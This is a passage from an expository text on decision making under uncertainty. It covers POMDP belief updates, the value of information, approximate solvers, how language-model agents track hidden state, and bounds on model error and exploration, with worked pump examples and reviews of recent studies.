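When the agent sees the state and knows the model, it can solve the problem by computation alone. Dynamic programming solves the equation for V(s) and gives the best action in every state. If there are too many states for that, the agent can use model predictive control, in which it plans a limited number of steps ahead from the current state, takes only the first action, and plans again from the next state.

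When the model is known but the state is hidden, the agent also has to estimate the state from a series of imperfect readings, which engineers call *filtering*. Estimating the state and choosing an action can be handled separately if the state changes linearly, the noise follows a normal distribution and the penalty grows with the square of the error. The best controller then computes its average estimate of the state and acts as if that estimate were correct. This doesn't work in general. In the pump problem, for example, assuming the more likely condition could lead to the wrong choice.

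When the agent sees the state but does not know the model, it needs data about what its actions do. In *system identification*, engineers record how a system responds to various inputs and fit a model to the data. For example, they might run a heater at several settings and estimate how much each one warms the room. The goal in reinforcement learning is instead a good policy, which the agent may learn without an accurate model.

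In the last cell, each unknown makes the other harder to learn. Someone can treat a motor's noise as evidence of a worn seal only if they know how pumps with worn seals sound. To learn that, they need to know which of the pumps they have heard had worn seals.

The two gaps may not be equally hard to deal with. In *Agent Design Space*, another section of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth compare ten properties of agents and conclude that uncertainty about the state probably complicates an agent's reasoning the most.

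### Four sources of uncertainty

The textbook *Algorithms for decision making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022) divides the subject differently, by four sources of uncertainty: the outcomes of actions, the model, the current state, and the behaviour of other agents, which it calls *interaction uncertainty*. The table above covers the state in its rows and the model, with its uncertain outcomes, in its columns, but it doesn't cover other agents.

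Other agents can sometimes be left out safely. Russell and Norvig would count something as another agent if its behaviour is best described as pursuing a goal whose success depends on what the first agent does. If a supplier changes the price of spare pumps at random, a plant manager can estimate the odds of each price from past invoices and include them in the transition model. But if the supplier watches her orders and charges more when she seems desperate, the odds depend on her own policy and how the supplier interprets it, so the old invoices become a poor guide as soon as she changes the way she orders.

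Having an opponent can also change what a good policy looks like. In an MDP, an agent never needs to choose at random, because at least one of the best policies always picks the same action in a given state. Against an opponent, such a policy may be a weakness, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always plays rock will lose to anyone who notices.

None of the four sources covers an agent that doesn't know what counts as success. Alex's Notes give Russell and Norvig's example of a personal assistant that has to learn its owner's preferences. According to *CSE 573*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, an agent that doesn't know the physics of its environment has to explore, but one that doesn't know how it will be scored has to observe or consult the human it works for, since more exploring won't reveal what that person wants.

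### Plans that have to work without odds

Researchers in AI planning often work with models that list the possible results of an action without giving their probabilities. Russell and Norvig call such a model *nondeterministic*, and a model with probabilities *stochastic*. They also use *nondeterministic* more broadly, for any environment where the state and action do not determine what happens next, whether or not the probabilities are known. Some authors treat the two words as synonyms.

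Without probabilities, a planner can't maximise an average, so it looks for a plan that succeeds in every possible case. If the agent receives no observations while it acts, this is *conformant planning*, and the plan is a fixed sequence of actions. If the agent does receive observations, it is *contingent planning*, and the plan can branch on them.

Both are possible in the four-cell corridor with reliable moves, where the goal is the third cell and the agent starts in one of the other three. Suppose first that the agent can't recognise the goal. It can still be sure of finishing there by moving east three times and then west once. The three moves east bring it to the fourth cell wherever it started, because the end wall stops it there, and the move west takes it to the goal.

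If the agent can recognise the goal, it can use a shorter plan with branches. It moves east up to twice, stopping if it sees the goal. If it still hasn't seen the goal, it is in the fourth cell and moves west. This takes one, two or three moves, depending on its starting cell, whereas the agent that cannot see the goal always takes four.

Now suppose that any move may go the wrong way. If the model doesn't include the odds of this, no plan is guaranteed to work, since every move might go wrong. With odds, the planner can at least compare plans. If one move in ten goes the wrong way and the three starting cells are equally likely, the four-move plan ends on the goal about 71% of the time. *Sequential Decision Theory*, a chapter of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, makes the same distinction. Under a nondeterministic model, the planner looks for a plan that works whatever happens, and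 may also look for the one with the best worst case. Under a probabilistic model, it looks for the plan with the best average result, which is useful if the agent carries out the plan many times.

### Model-based and model-free, online and offline

An agent that does not know its transition model can use *model-based* reinforcement learning, in which it plans with a model of the environment or practises on it. It may have to learn this model first. The agent can also use *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which it learns a policy, or estimates of each action's return, from experience without building an explicit model.

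The example of the three lamps and three unlabelled switches shows how model-based and model-free agents differ. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lighting the green lamp. A model-based agent learns which lamp each switch controls and works out that it should press the left-hand one. A model-free agent learns only that pressing the left-hand switch has earned rewards and pressing the others has not. Both now do equally well. If the designer moves the reward to the red lamp and tells both agents, the model-based agent can press the correct switch at once, while the model-free agent has to try the switches again. Researchers also disagree about whether a model-free agent can nevertheless come to hold a model of its environment.

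The term "model-based" has a different meaning in Russell and Norvig's textbook than in reinforcement learning. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of notes on the later version of their chapter, explains that a "model-based reflex agent" uses a transition model and a sensor model to keep track of the parts of the world it cannot see. The agent may then choose its action by a simple rule, without planning. In reinforcement learning, the model is used mainly to predict what actions will do.

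The other division concerns where the data come from. In *online* learning, the agent gathers data by acting, so it can try whatever it is unsure about. In *offline* learning, it has only a fixed record of what somebody else did. If the plant's operators replaced every pump at 5,000 hours, their log contains nothing about older pumps. An offline learner can't run a pump past that age to see what happens, but it also doesn't risk breaking one.

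*Agent Design Space* uses "offline" and "online" differently from reinforcement learning. It defines offline reasoning as the computation an agent does before it has to act, and online reasoning as the computation it does between observing and acting. A program might learn a table of actions by playing a game thousands of times, then look up each move in the table. A reinforcement learning researcher would say the program learned online, while Poole and Mackworth would say it now reasons offline.

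### Where the two traditions meet

The classes from decision theory correspond roughly to these AI terms:

| Decision theory | What the agent has | Nearest description in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The one outcome of each action | Known, deterministic and fully observable |
| Risk | A probability for each outcome | MDP or POMDP with a known model and known starting odds |
| Ignorance | A list of outcomes without probabilities | Nondeterministic model, with conformant or contingent planning |
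| Ambiguity | Several plausible probability distributions | A set of candidate transition models, as in a robust MDP |
| Unawareness | An incomplete list of outcomes | No category in the lists above |

POMDPs fall under risk even though the agent can't see the state, because it has probabilities for the possible states. A solitaire player who shuffles well, for example, knows that every order of the cards is equally probable, and the rules determine everything else. Every way of playing therefore has a definite chance of winning, even if nobody can calculate it. A hidden state leads to ignorance only when the agent also has no probabilities for where it started, like the planner that had to allow for every starting cell in the corridor.

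The unknown model has no row of its own, because an agent that learns can move from ignorance towards risk as it observes more outcomes. Decision theory classifies a choice by what the agent knows when it chooses, while the AI category covers problems in which the agent's choices may add to that knowledge.

Some of the vocabulary is misleading. An AI paper on "planning under uncertainty" usually assumes that the odds are known, and so deals with what Luce and Raiffa called risk. "State" also has two meanings, though the difference is less obvious. For Savage, a state of the world settles everything relevant to the choice, including what each available action would lead to, so it can include the fact that a pump will break if anyone starts it today. In an MDP, the state describes only the present, and what happens next may still depend on chance.

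### How the description changes the labels

These labels apply to a description of a problem, and the same problem can often be described in more than one way. Russell and Norvig point out that poker is deterministic if the agent can keep track of the order of the cards in the deck, and nondeterministic otherwise. The labels can also depend on how detailed the description is. *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a traveller abroad who knows which country she is in but is lost in the airport. Her location is observed if the state is a country and hidden if it is a point on the airport map.

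The choice of variables can change which cell of the two-by-two table a problem belongs in. Suppose half the pumps in a plant have good seals and half have worn ones, and the seals do not change. Each month, a pump with a good seal has a 2% chance of breaking, and one with a worn seal has a 30% chance. If the agent can see the seals and the state includes them, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

Now suppose the casings are closed and the state includes only whether a pump is running or broken. The agent can still observe this state, but it is no longer enough to predict what happens next. A running pump has a 16% chance of breaking in its first month. Pumps with worn seals tend to break early, so one that survives the month is more likely to have a good seal, and its chance of breaking in the second month is 13.7%. After a year of service, the monthly chance has fallen to 2.5%. Because the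 chance depends on the pump's history as well as its current state, the process no longer has the Markov property. The engineer can restore the property by putting the seal's condition back into the state, but the agent can't see the seal, so the problem is now a POMDP.

She can instead add the pump's history to the state. If the state is "running, with 12 months of service", the chance of breaking next month is 2.5%, and nothing else in the pump's past would change that figure. The agent can observe the months of service and knows the odds of breaking for each number of months, so the problem is an MDP again. This agent still has less information than one that sees the seals, so it has to treat all pumps of the same age alike, while the other agent can replace only the worn ones.

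Treating the agent's whole history of actions and observations as the state turns any POMDP with known models and known starting probabilities into a fully observable MDP. The agent always knows this state, and each step adds one action and one observation to it. Often a short stretch of recent history is enough. For example, two frames of a video game show both where a ball is and which way it is moving, while one frame shows only where it is. When the agent needs a longer history, the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are more than a trillion histories after 20 steps.

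An unknown transition model can be treated as a hidden state. The agent facing the three switches sees every lamp but does not know the wiring. If the engineer makes the wiring part of the state, the transition model is known, because the wiring determines what each switch does. The wiring is still hidden, but each press gives the agent an observation that helps reveal it. To use this description, the engineer has to list every possible wiring, and to treat the problem as a POMDP she must also give each one a probability. This is easy for three switches, which can be wired to three lamps in only six ways, but someone starting a new video game has no such list of everything the buttons might do.

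## How can an agent act well when it cannot see the state?

An agent that can't see the state can work out how probable each state is if it knows how the state changes and how its observations depend on the state. This probability distribution over states is its *belief*. The agent can update its belief after every observation, choose actions by their average value under that belief, and make an extra observation when the expected benefit justifies it. These calculations fit on half a page for a single pump, but nobody can carry them out in full for most larger problems, and language-model agents rarely attempt them.

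### Updating a belief

A POMDP has eight parts, (S, A, T, R, γ, Ω, Z, b₀). The first five are the same as in an MDP, Ω is the set of possible observations, and b₀ is the agent's initial belief. The observation model Z(o | a, s′) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′.

Suppose the agent holds the belief b, takes action a and then observes o. It updates its belief in two steps. It first predicts how the action has changed the state, before using the observation:

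b̄(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summed over all states s.

It then corrects this prediction with Bayes' rule. The probability of s′ given the observation is proportional to the probability of the observation given s′, multiplied by the predicted probability of s′:

b′(s′) = Z(o | a, s′) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | b, a).

The denominator is the total probability of seeing o, which is the sum of Z(o | a, s′) b̄(s′) over all s′. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

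In the pump problem, suppose the agent can test the pump before choosing, and that the test gives the right answer 85% of the time whether the pump is sound or faulty. The agent starts with a fault probability of 0.2. Testing doesn't change the pump, so the prediction step leaves this figure alone. Among 100 such pumps, the average results are:

| | Test result "sound" | Test result "faulty" | Total |
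|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pumps | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Faulty pumps | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

A "sound" result therefore has a probability of 0.71 and lowers the fault probability to 3/71, or 0.042. A "faulty" result raises it to 17/29, or 0.586. This is below the test's 85% accuracy because sound pumps are four times as common as faulty ones and produce 12 of every 29 "faulty" results. The agent should run the pump when the fault probability is below 0.133, so it runs it after a "sound" result and replaces it after a "faulty" one.

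The prediction step matters when the state can change unobserved. Suppose the pump passes its test and then stands idle, and each month an intact seal has a 5% chance of drying out and cracking. The fault probability rises from 0.042 to 0.090 after one month and 0.136 after two, which is above the threshold. An agent that skipped the prediction step would still trust the old test result a year later, when the fault probability would be 0.48.

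### Why the belief can replace the history

Two agents may have seen different things and still hold the same belief. If one test indicates that the pump is sound and another that it is faulty, in either order, the results cancel and the fault probability returns to 0.2, the same as for an agent that never tested the pump. Under any plan, both agents face the same probabilities of future observations and rewards, because the future depends on the past only through the present state, and both agents assign each state the same probability.

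The belief is therefore a *sufficient statistic* of the history, meaning that an agent that keeps only its belief can do as well as one that remembers the whole history. Keeping only the belief can also save a lot of memory. Twenty tests of a pump can produce over a million sequences of results but only 21 beliefs, since only the number of "sound" results matters.

This turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so nothing in this new problem is hidden from it. The reward for an action is its average reward under the belief, r(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a), and each possible observation leads to a new belief. Testing the pump, for example, moves the agent from 0.2 to 0.042 with probability 0.71 and to 0.586 with probability 0.29. The equation for the value of a state in an MDP then becomes

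V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ],

where the sum runs over the observations and b′ is the belief that follows each one.

### What an observation is worth

Without the test, the agent replaces the pump, which is worth 2. With the test, it runs the pump after a "sound" result, which is worth 10 − 60 × 0.042 = 7.46 on average, and otherwise replaces it. The average is

0.71 × 7.46 + 0.29 × 2 = 5.88.

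The test raises the expected value from 2 to 5.88. The difference, 3.88, is the *value of information*, the most the agent should pay for the test. Out of 100 pumps, the test lets the agent run 68 sound ones that it would otherwise have replaced, gaining 8 on each. It also leads the agent to run 3 faulty ones, losing 52 on each. The net gain is 544 − 156 = 388, or 3.88 per pump.

A perfect test would let the agent run every sound pump and replace every faulty one, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Perfect information about the pump's condition is therefore worth 6.4, and the agent should never pay more than that for any test.

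An observation has value only if it could change what the agent does. If only 1 pump in 100 were faulty, a "faulty" result would raise the fault probability to 0.054. The agent would run the pump whatever the result, so the test would have no value.

But for a single agent that maximises expected value, free information never has negative value. The agent could ignore the test result and do what it would have done anyway, so having the test can't lower the value of its best policy. This holds only on average, since 3 of the 71 pumps that pass the test will break, and only by the agent's own probabilities. If the agent thinks the test is 85% accurate but it is really no better than a coin toss, running the pumps that pass gives an average of 0, compared with 2 for replacing them all. In this problem, an agent that believes the test is 85% accurate does worse with it than without it if the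 true accuracy is below about 62%.

The guarantee also fails for some agents that do not maximise expected value. The maxmin agent with Ellsberg's urn, for example, would sometimes pay to avoid free information. Information can also leave an agent worse off when other people respond to what it knows.

Several observations together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. After one "faulty" result, a second test is worthless on its own, because even a "sound" result would only bring the fault probability back to 0.2, and the agent would still replace the pump. Two more tests together are worth 1.71, because two "sound" results would bring the probability down to 0.042, low enough to change the agent's decision. An agent that looks only one test ahead would therefore stop testing too early.

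### Plans as straight lines

To look further ahead, the agent can compare whole plans. If it has one free test, it has three sensible plans, whose values depend on the fault probability p:

| Plan | Average value | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Run the pump regardless | 10 − 60p | below 0.026 |
| Run it only if the test says "sound" | 8.8 − 14.6p | from 0.026 to 0.466 |
| Replace it regardless | 2 | above 0.466 |

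Each value is a straight line when plotted against p, because it is the average of what the plan earns with a sound pump and with a faulty one, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's best value at each p is the highest of the three lines. If the test costs 1, the middle line drops by 1, and the agent should buy the test only if p is between about 0.048 and 0.397.

In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik proved the general result that the best value over any finite number of steps is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions of the belief. Each plan has one value for each possible starting state, and the agent averages these values, weighting each by the probability its belief gives that state.

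The resulting value function is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, and this is another reason why information can't hurt. An observation replaces the old belief with one of several new ones, whose average is the old belief: 0.71 × 0.042 + 0.29 × 0.586 = 0.2. A convex function's average over the new beliefs is at least its value at the old one.

The number of plans grows quickly with their length, since a plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations. With three actions and two possible observations after each, there are 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and about 14 million four-step plans. A solver can discard every plan that is never the best at any belief, but often too many remain.

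### How hard the problem is

This difficulty is inherent in the problem, not just in one method. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that solving a POMDP over a finite horizon is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. Most computer scientists expect such problems to need exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved it. An MDP over a finite horizon takes only polynomial time to solve, so hiding the state makes planning much harder even when the agent still knows every probability.

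Over an infinite horizon, the problem is *undecidable*. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and every target, whether some policy has an expected return above the target.

The result matters less in practice because an agent rarely needs an exact answer. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −10 and 10, the rewards after the first 100 steps change the return by less than 0.003. The agent can ignore those steps and solve a finite problem. That problem may still take too long to solve, so most practical methods also approximate the belief, the plan or both.

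### Approximate methods

One of the simplest shortcuts, QMDP, assumes that the state will become visible after the next action. This makes planning almost as easy as in an MDP, but it gives the agent no reason to pay for information. Suppose the agent could test the pump for a fee or wait a day for free. It would expect to know the pump's condition tomorrow either way, so it would wait. The next day it would know no more than before, and would wait again.

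*Point-based* methods account for the value of information but plan for only a sample of beliefs. In *Point-based value iteration* (2003), Joelle Pineau, Geoff Gordon and Sebastian Thrun introduced a method that finds the best plan at each sampled belief and uses those plans everywhere else. In the pump example, sampling the fault probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.6 finds all three plans in the table. Sampling only 0.01 and 0.6 misses the plan that uses the test, and gives a value of 2 instead of 5.88 when the fault probability is 0.2. Later methods such as SARSOP therefore sample mainly the beliefs that an agent is likely to reach if it acts well.

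When there are too many states to list, the agent can represent its belief with a *particle filter*, a collection of sample states. For the pump, it might begin with 1,000 imaginary pumps, 200 of them faulty. After a "sound" result, it gives each sound pump a weight of 0.85 and each faulty one a weight of 0.15, then draws 1,000 new pumps in proportion to the weights. About 42 of them will be faulty, which matches the exact calculation. However, a rare state may drop out of the sample. With 100 particles and a fault probability of 0.01, there is a 37% chance that none is faulty, and then no test result can raise the agent's estimate of a fault above zero.

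David Silver and Joel Veness combined particles with tree search in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). Their planner, POMCP, repeatedly draws a state from the particles, simulates a sequence of actions from it and records which first actions lead to good results. It needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities, and it plans only for the agent's current belief.

An agent can also learn what to remember. A *recurrent neural network* carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each observation. Training adjusts the update rule so that the agent earns more reward. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone trained such a network on the video game Pong with half of the frames blanked out at random. The network received one frame at a time and learned to combine information across frames. Hausknecht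 and Stone considered this a workable alternative to giving the network several recent frames at once, but not a systematically better one. However, the numbers in a learned memory have no fixed meaning, so an engineer can't simply read off the probability that a seal is cracked.

A belief doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. If an agent's fault probability for the pump is wrong by ε, the agent loses at most 60ε on average when choosing between running and replacing the pump, and nothing if the estimated and true probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. In *Sparsity Is Necessary*, Majumdar (2026) derives a general bound of this kind for agents that choose among many tools, where the loss is at most proportional to the error in the belief.

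### Language-model agents and their histories

A language model is a program trained to continue text. In a language-model agent, the model receives a goal and the results of its actions so far, then writes its next action, such as a database query, which other software carries out. Researchers often describe the agent's problem as a POMDP. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* by Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), the hidden state includes database contents and the user's preferences, while the agent observes only messages and tool outputs.

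The simplest design gives the model its whole history. Abichandani and colleagues treat this history as the state of an MDP. This keeps all the evidence but doesn't supply any probabilities. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) notes that many such agents leave the model to infer the state implicitly each time it chooses an action. Two histories that support the same belief can also lead to different actions because they are worded differently.

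A related problem is that an agent may act differently when it starts twice from the same history. Abichandani and colleagues measured these disagreements and trained models to reduce them. Variation between runs fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 50.5%, and task progress improved in all eight. These results don't show that the agents tracked the state better, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

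### Summaries and stated confidence

Long histories take a lot of computation to process and contain much that no longer matters, so some agents keep a written summary instead. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to record its progress on the task, the actions it has already tried at that stage and any observations worth saving. Across eight environments, their agent completed 81.0% of tasks, which they report as a 23.9% improvement on the best earlier models that used the full history. It needed 9.5 steps on average instead of 13.0. They say the summary is not a probability estimate, so it can record that a drawer was empty but not that the key is probably in the kitchen.

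Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, added confidence to the summary. One copy of a model writes short claims about the environment and gives each one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". Another copy chooses the action from the goal, these claims and the latest observation, without seeing the full history. They trained both copies on one kind of text adventure and tested them on three. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed:

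| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with seven labels | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Claims with two labels | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Full history, trained on task success | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| PABU | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Summary without confidence labels | 39.4 | 45.3 |

The labels seem to help, since agents with only two of them did worse. But labelled claims did not always beat the full history. On cooking tasks, the larger model completed 75.5% with its full history and 69.0% with labelled claims. PABU's summaries did slightly better overall than the full history with the smaller model but clearly worse with the larger one, so PABU's earlier success may depend on the tasks and the training.

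The labels were also poor probabilities. Singh and colleagues converted them to numbers and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). It fell from 0.40 at the start of a task to 0.28 by step 14. An agent that always said 50% would score 0.25, so the labels were still worse than that, although the paper describes them as better. The conversion may be partly at fault, because it counts "unknown" as a probability of 0. The score also depends on another language model's judgment of which claims were true. The agent apparently benefited from separating firmer claims from weaker ones even though the numbers were wrong.

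Some agents state a probability directly. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) updates an estimate along with written evidence for it. The paper states that this only resembles Bayesian updating, because the language model produces each new estimate without calculating how likely the evidence was. The agent also keeps access to its whole history, so the stated belief supplements that history and doesn't replace it.

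### An external filter

Another approach is to let ordinary software calculate the belief. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) put a Bayesian filter between the environment and the language model. The filter applies the two update steps exactly, and the model sees only the resulting probabilities, not the history. They prove that the model's choices then depend only on the belief, but the model can still choose badly when the probabilities are right.

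The design was tested on the tiger problem, a standard small POMDP in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent gains 10 for opening the safe door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door after one reading is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5 on average. After two readings that agree, the chance of being right is 97%, and opening the door is worth about 6.7 on average.

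The researchers played 40 games with each of three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. An agent that saw only the latest reading and an agent that wrote its own description of its belief both opened a door at once in every game, and each chose correctly 32 times. The third agent, which used the filter, listened 1.45 more times on average and chose correctly 38 times. Its average return was 3.06, compared with −12.00 for the others, but the 95% intervals overlap. The filter's interval, −4.41 to 8.24, also includes zero, contrary to what the paper says. When the researchers switched off the correction step, the belief stayed at 50:50, and the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

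On a larger problem with 64 states, in which the agent had to find and exploit vulnerable machines in a network, the filter did not clearly help. The agent with the filter had an average return of −2.80, against 7.87 for the agent with a written belief, and the intervals were wide and overlapping. The researchers had planned six comparisons but had the budget for only two, and neither included an agent that reads its whole history, which is the more usual design. The results suggest that GPT-4o can use a correct belief in a very small problem, but they provide little evidence of how well it forms one.

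Someone also has to supply the filter's transition and observation models, which is easy for two doors and much harder for a company's software. The agents in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) face both a hidden state and an unknown model. They learn a model and plan with particles drawn from it.

### Do language-model agents act on what they believe?

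The most direct evidence comes from games in which researchers can calculate the correct belief. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as finding an object under one of several cups by lifting one cup at a time. The agents were three small open models that read both text and images. Before each action, the agent wrote down which answers were still possible. The researchers used the simulator's rules to work out which answers the evidence allowed, and compared these with the agent's list.

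Before training, the agents' lists of possible answers were exactly right on about 47% to 48% of turns in one set of seven games. They were right on 76% to 82% of turns in another set, where the agent explores a large picture through a small window. The agents also often ignored their own lists. Their instructions told them to wait until the evidence identified the answer, but when the evidence was insufficient and the list still named several answers, they answered on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark.

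Sin and colleagues then trained the models by comparing each action with the choice of a teacher program that knew the exact belief. Answering too early brought a large penalty, even if the answer was correct, while taking one extra step brought a very small one. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose above that of the original model without a written list, by 17.1 percentage points on average. Training with a similar algorithm that rewarded only the final answer lowered accuracy by 1 point on average. That reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-supported answer.

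The table compares list-writing agents before and after this training, on new examples of the seven games. An answer counts as early if the agent gave it when the best-supported answer still had a probability below 0.95.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Early answers (%) | Lists exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.1 → 48.5 | 64.2 → 34.7 | 47.8 → 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.5 → 36.2 | 95.1 → 34.5 | 46.8 → 41.0 |
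| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9 → 31.1 | 88.9 → 43.1 | 48.4 → 45.5 |

After training, all three models gave more correct answers, but two wrote less accurate lists. Training mainly taught them to keep looking while their lists still named several answers. They now failed to do this on at most 2.2% of the relevant turns. Rewarding one model only for the accuracy of its lists did not change its score on these games. Poor tracking is still a serious limit, though. The teacher solved 97.5% of the same games, about twice as many as the best trained model. Larger models may do better, but the experiment did not include any.

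In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simple decoders to estimate, from the internal activity of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where the model believed it was in a grid, rather than asking it. They inferred the model's preferences from its moves, then measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the decoded belief. Over 3,194 decisions, this loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. But the decoded beliefs became vaguer after reasoning, and the value of perfect information about the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314.

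This is weaker evidence about hidden states, because the model could see the whole grid. The vagueness may also come from the decoder, which identified the exact cell only 13.1% of the time after the model reasoned, in states not seen in training. But the study's results, like those of the cup games, suggest that an agent's actions can come to fit its beliefs better without those beliefs becoming more accurate.

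## How can an agent act well when it does not know what its actions do?

If an agent sees the state but does not know the transition model, it needs data, which it often has to get by taking actions that may turn out badly. How much it should experiment depends on how long it can use what it learns and whether it can recover from a bad result. If it can't experiment, it can look for a policy that does tolerably well under every transition model that is plausible given its data.

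### Estimating the transition model

The plug-in method, which takes an observed proportion as the true rate, also works for transition probabilities. If the agent has taken action a in state s N(s, a) times, and N(s, a, s′) of those times led to state s′, the estimate is

T̂(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

Suppose a plant logged 20 days of running a new make of pump, and the pump broke on two of them. The estimated probability of breaking is 0.1 per day. If that is the true rate, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.067 after 20 days and 0.0067 after 2,000, so ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times the data.

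The agent needs separate counts for every combination of state and action, and it has no estimate for one it has never tried. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, call a state *known* once the agent has tried every action there often enough to trust the estimates. The number of trials their formula requires grows at least with the fourth power of both the number of states and the number of steps the agent plans ahead. That is far too many for most real machines, but they mainly wanted to prove that the number does not grow exponentially.

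### What a slightly wrong model costs

Kearns and Singh also proved the *simulation lemma*. If every estimated probability and reward is close enough to the truth, every policy has nearly the same return in the model as in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its modern form. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, suppose the agent knows them, and let ε be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states in any one step. For any policy, the difference between its value in the model, V̂, and its true value, V, is then at most

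|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

The possible error grows with the square of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. A wrong next state can change the rest of the return by at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest return possible. The model can make this error at every step, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Errors in the rewards are less serious because, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, they don't have this quadratic effect.

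The table shows the bound when the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, next to a tighter bound by Lobel and Parr:

| Discount γ | Largest possible return | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the original bound is useless, since no error can exceed 1,000. It allows the model to misplace another 1% at every step without end, which soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead follow the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. At each step that share loses at most 1% of what is left of it, which gives the bound

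1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The bound in this formula cannot be tightened, because one known case reaches it exactly. Suppose a pump earns 1 per day and never breaks, but the model includes a 1% chance each day that it breaks for good. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the pump is worth 100, but its value under the model is 50.3. An error of one percentage point in the daily chance of breaking therefore removes about half the pump's estimated value.

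An agent that plans with the wrong model may lose up to twice the bound, because it may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it chooses, each by as much as the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better guarantees will require training models differently, not tightening the mathematics.

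A model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that weights each error by how often the policy takes that action in that state. If an agent always runs its pumps at half speed, the model's errors about full speed don't affect the predicted value of its policy. But those errors can still keep the agent from discovering that full speed would be better.

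### Exploring by optimism

An agent that always follows its current estimates may never try the best action. Kearns and Singh's algorithm deals with this by making two plans. It treats all the states the agent doesn't yet know as a single state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave. One plan maximizes return within the known states, and the other maximizes the chance of leaving them. At least one plan must be useful, because if the best possible policy gets much more reward than the agent can get within the known states, that policy must often leave them, so the agent can leave them too and learn something new.

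*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, an algorithm that considers every transition model statistically compatible with the transitions it has observed. It picks the model that would allow the highest average reward and follows the best policy for that model. The agent then either earns a high reward, if the model is right, or collects data that help to rule it out. UCRL2 makes a new plan whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled since the last plan.

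Jaksch and colleagues measure success by *regret*, which here means the difference between what the best policy would earn on average and what the agent earns while it is still learning. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most

34 D S √(A T log(T/δ)).

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions in each state, and T is now the number of steps, not the transition model. D is the *diameter*, the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, regret is of order DS√(AT). Regret grows with the square root of T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero and roughly halves when the agent runs four times as long.

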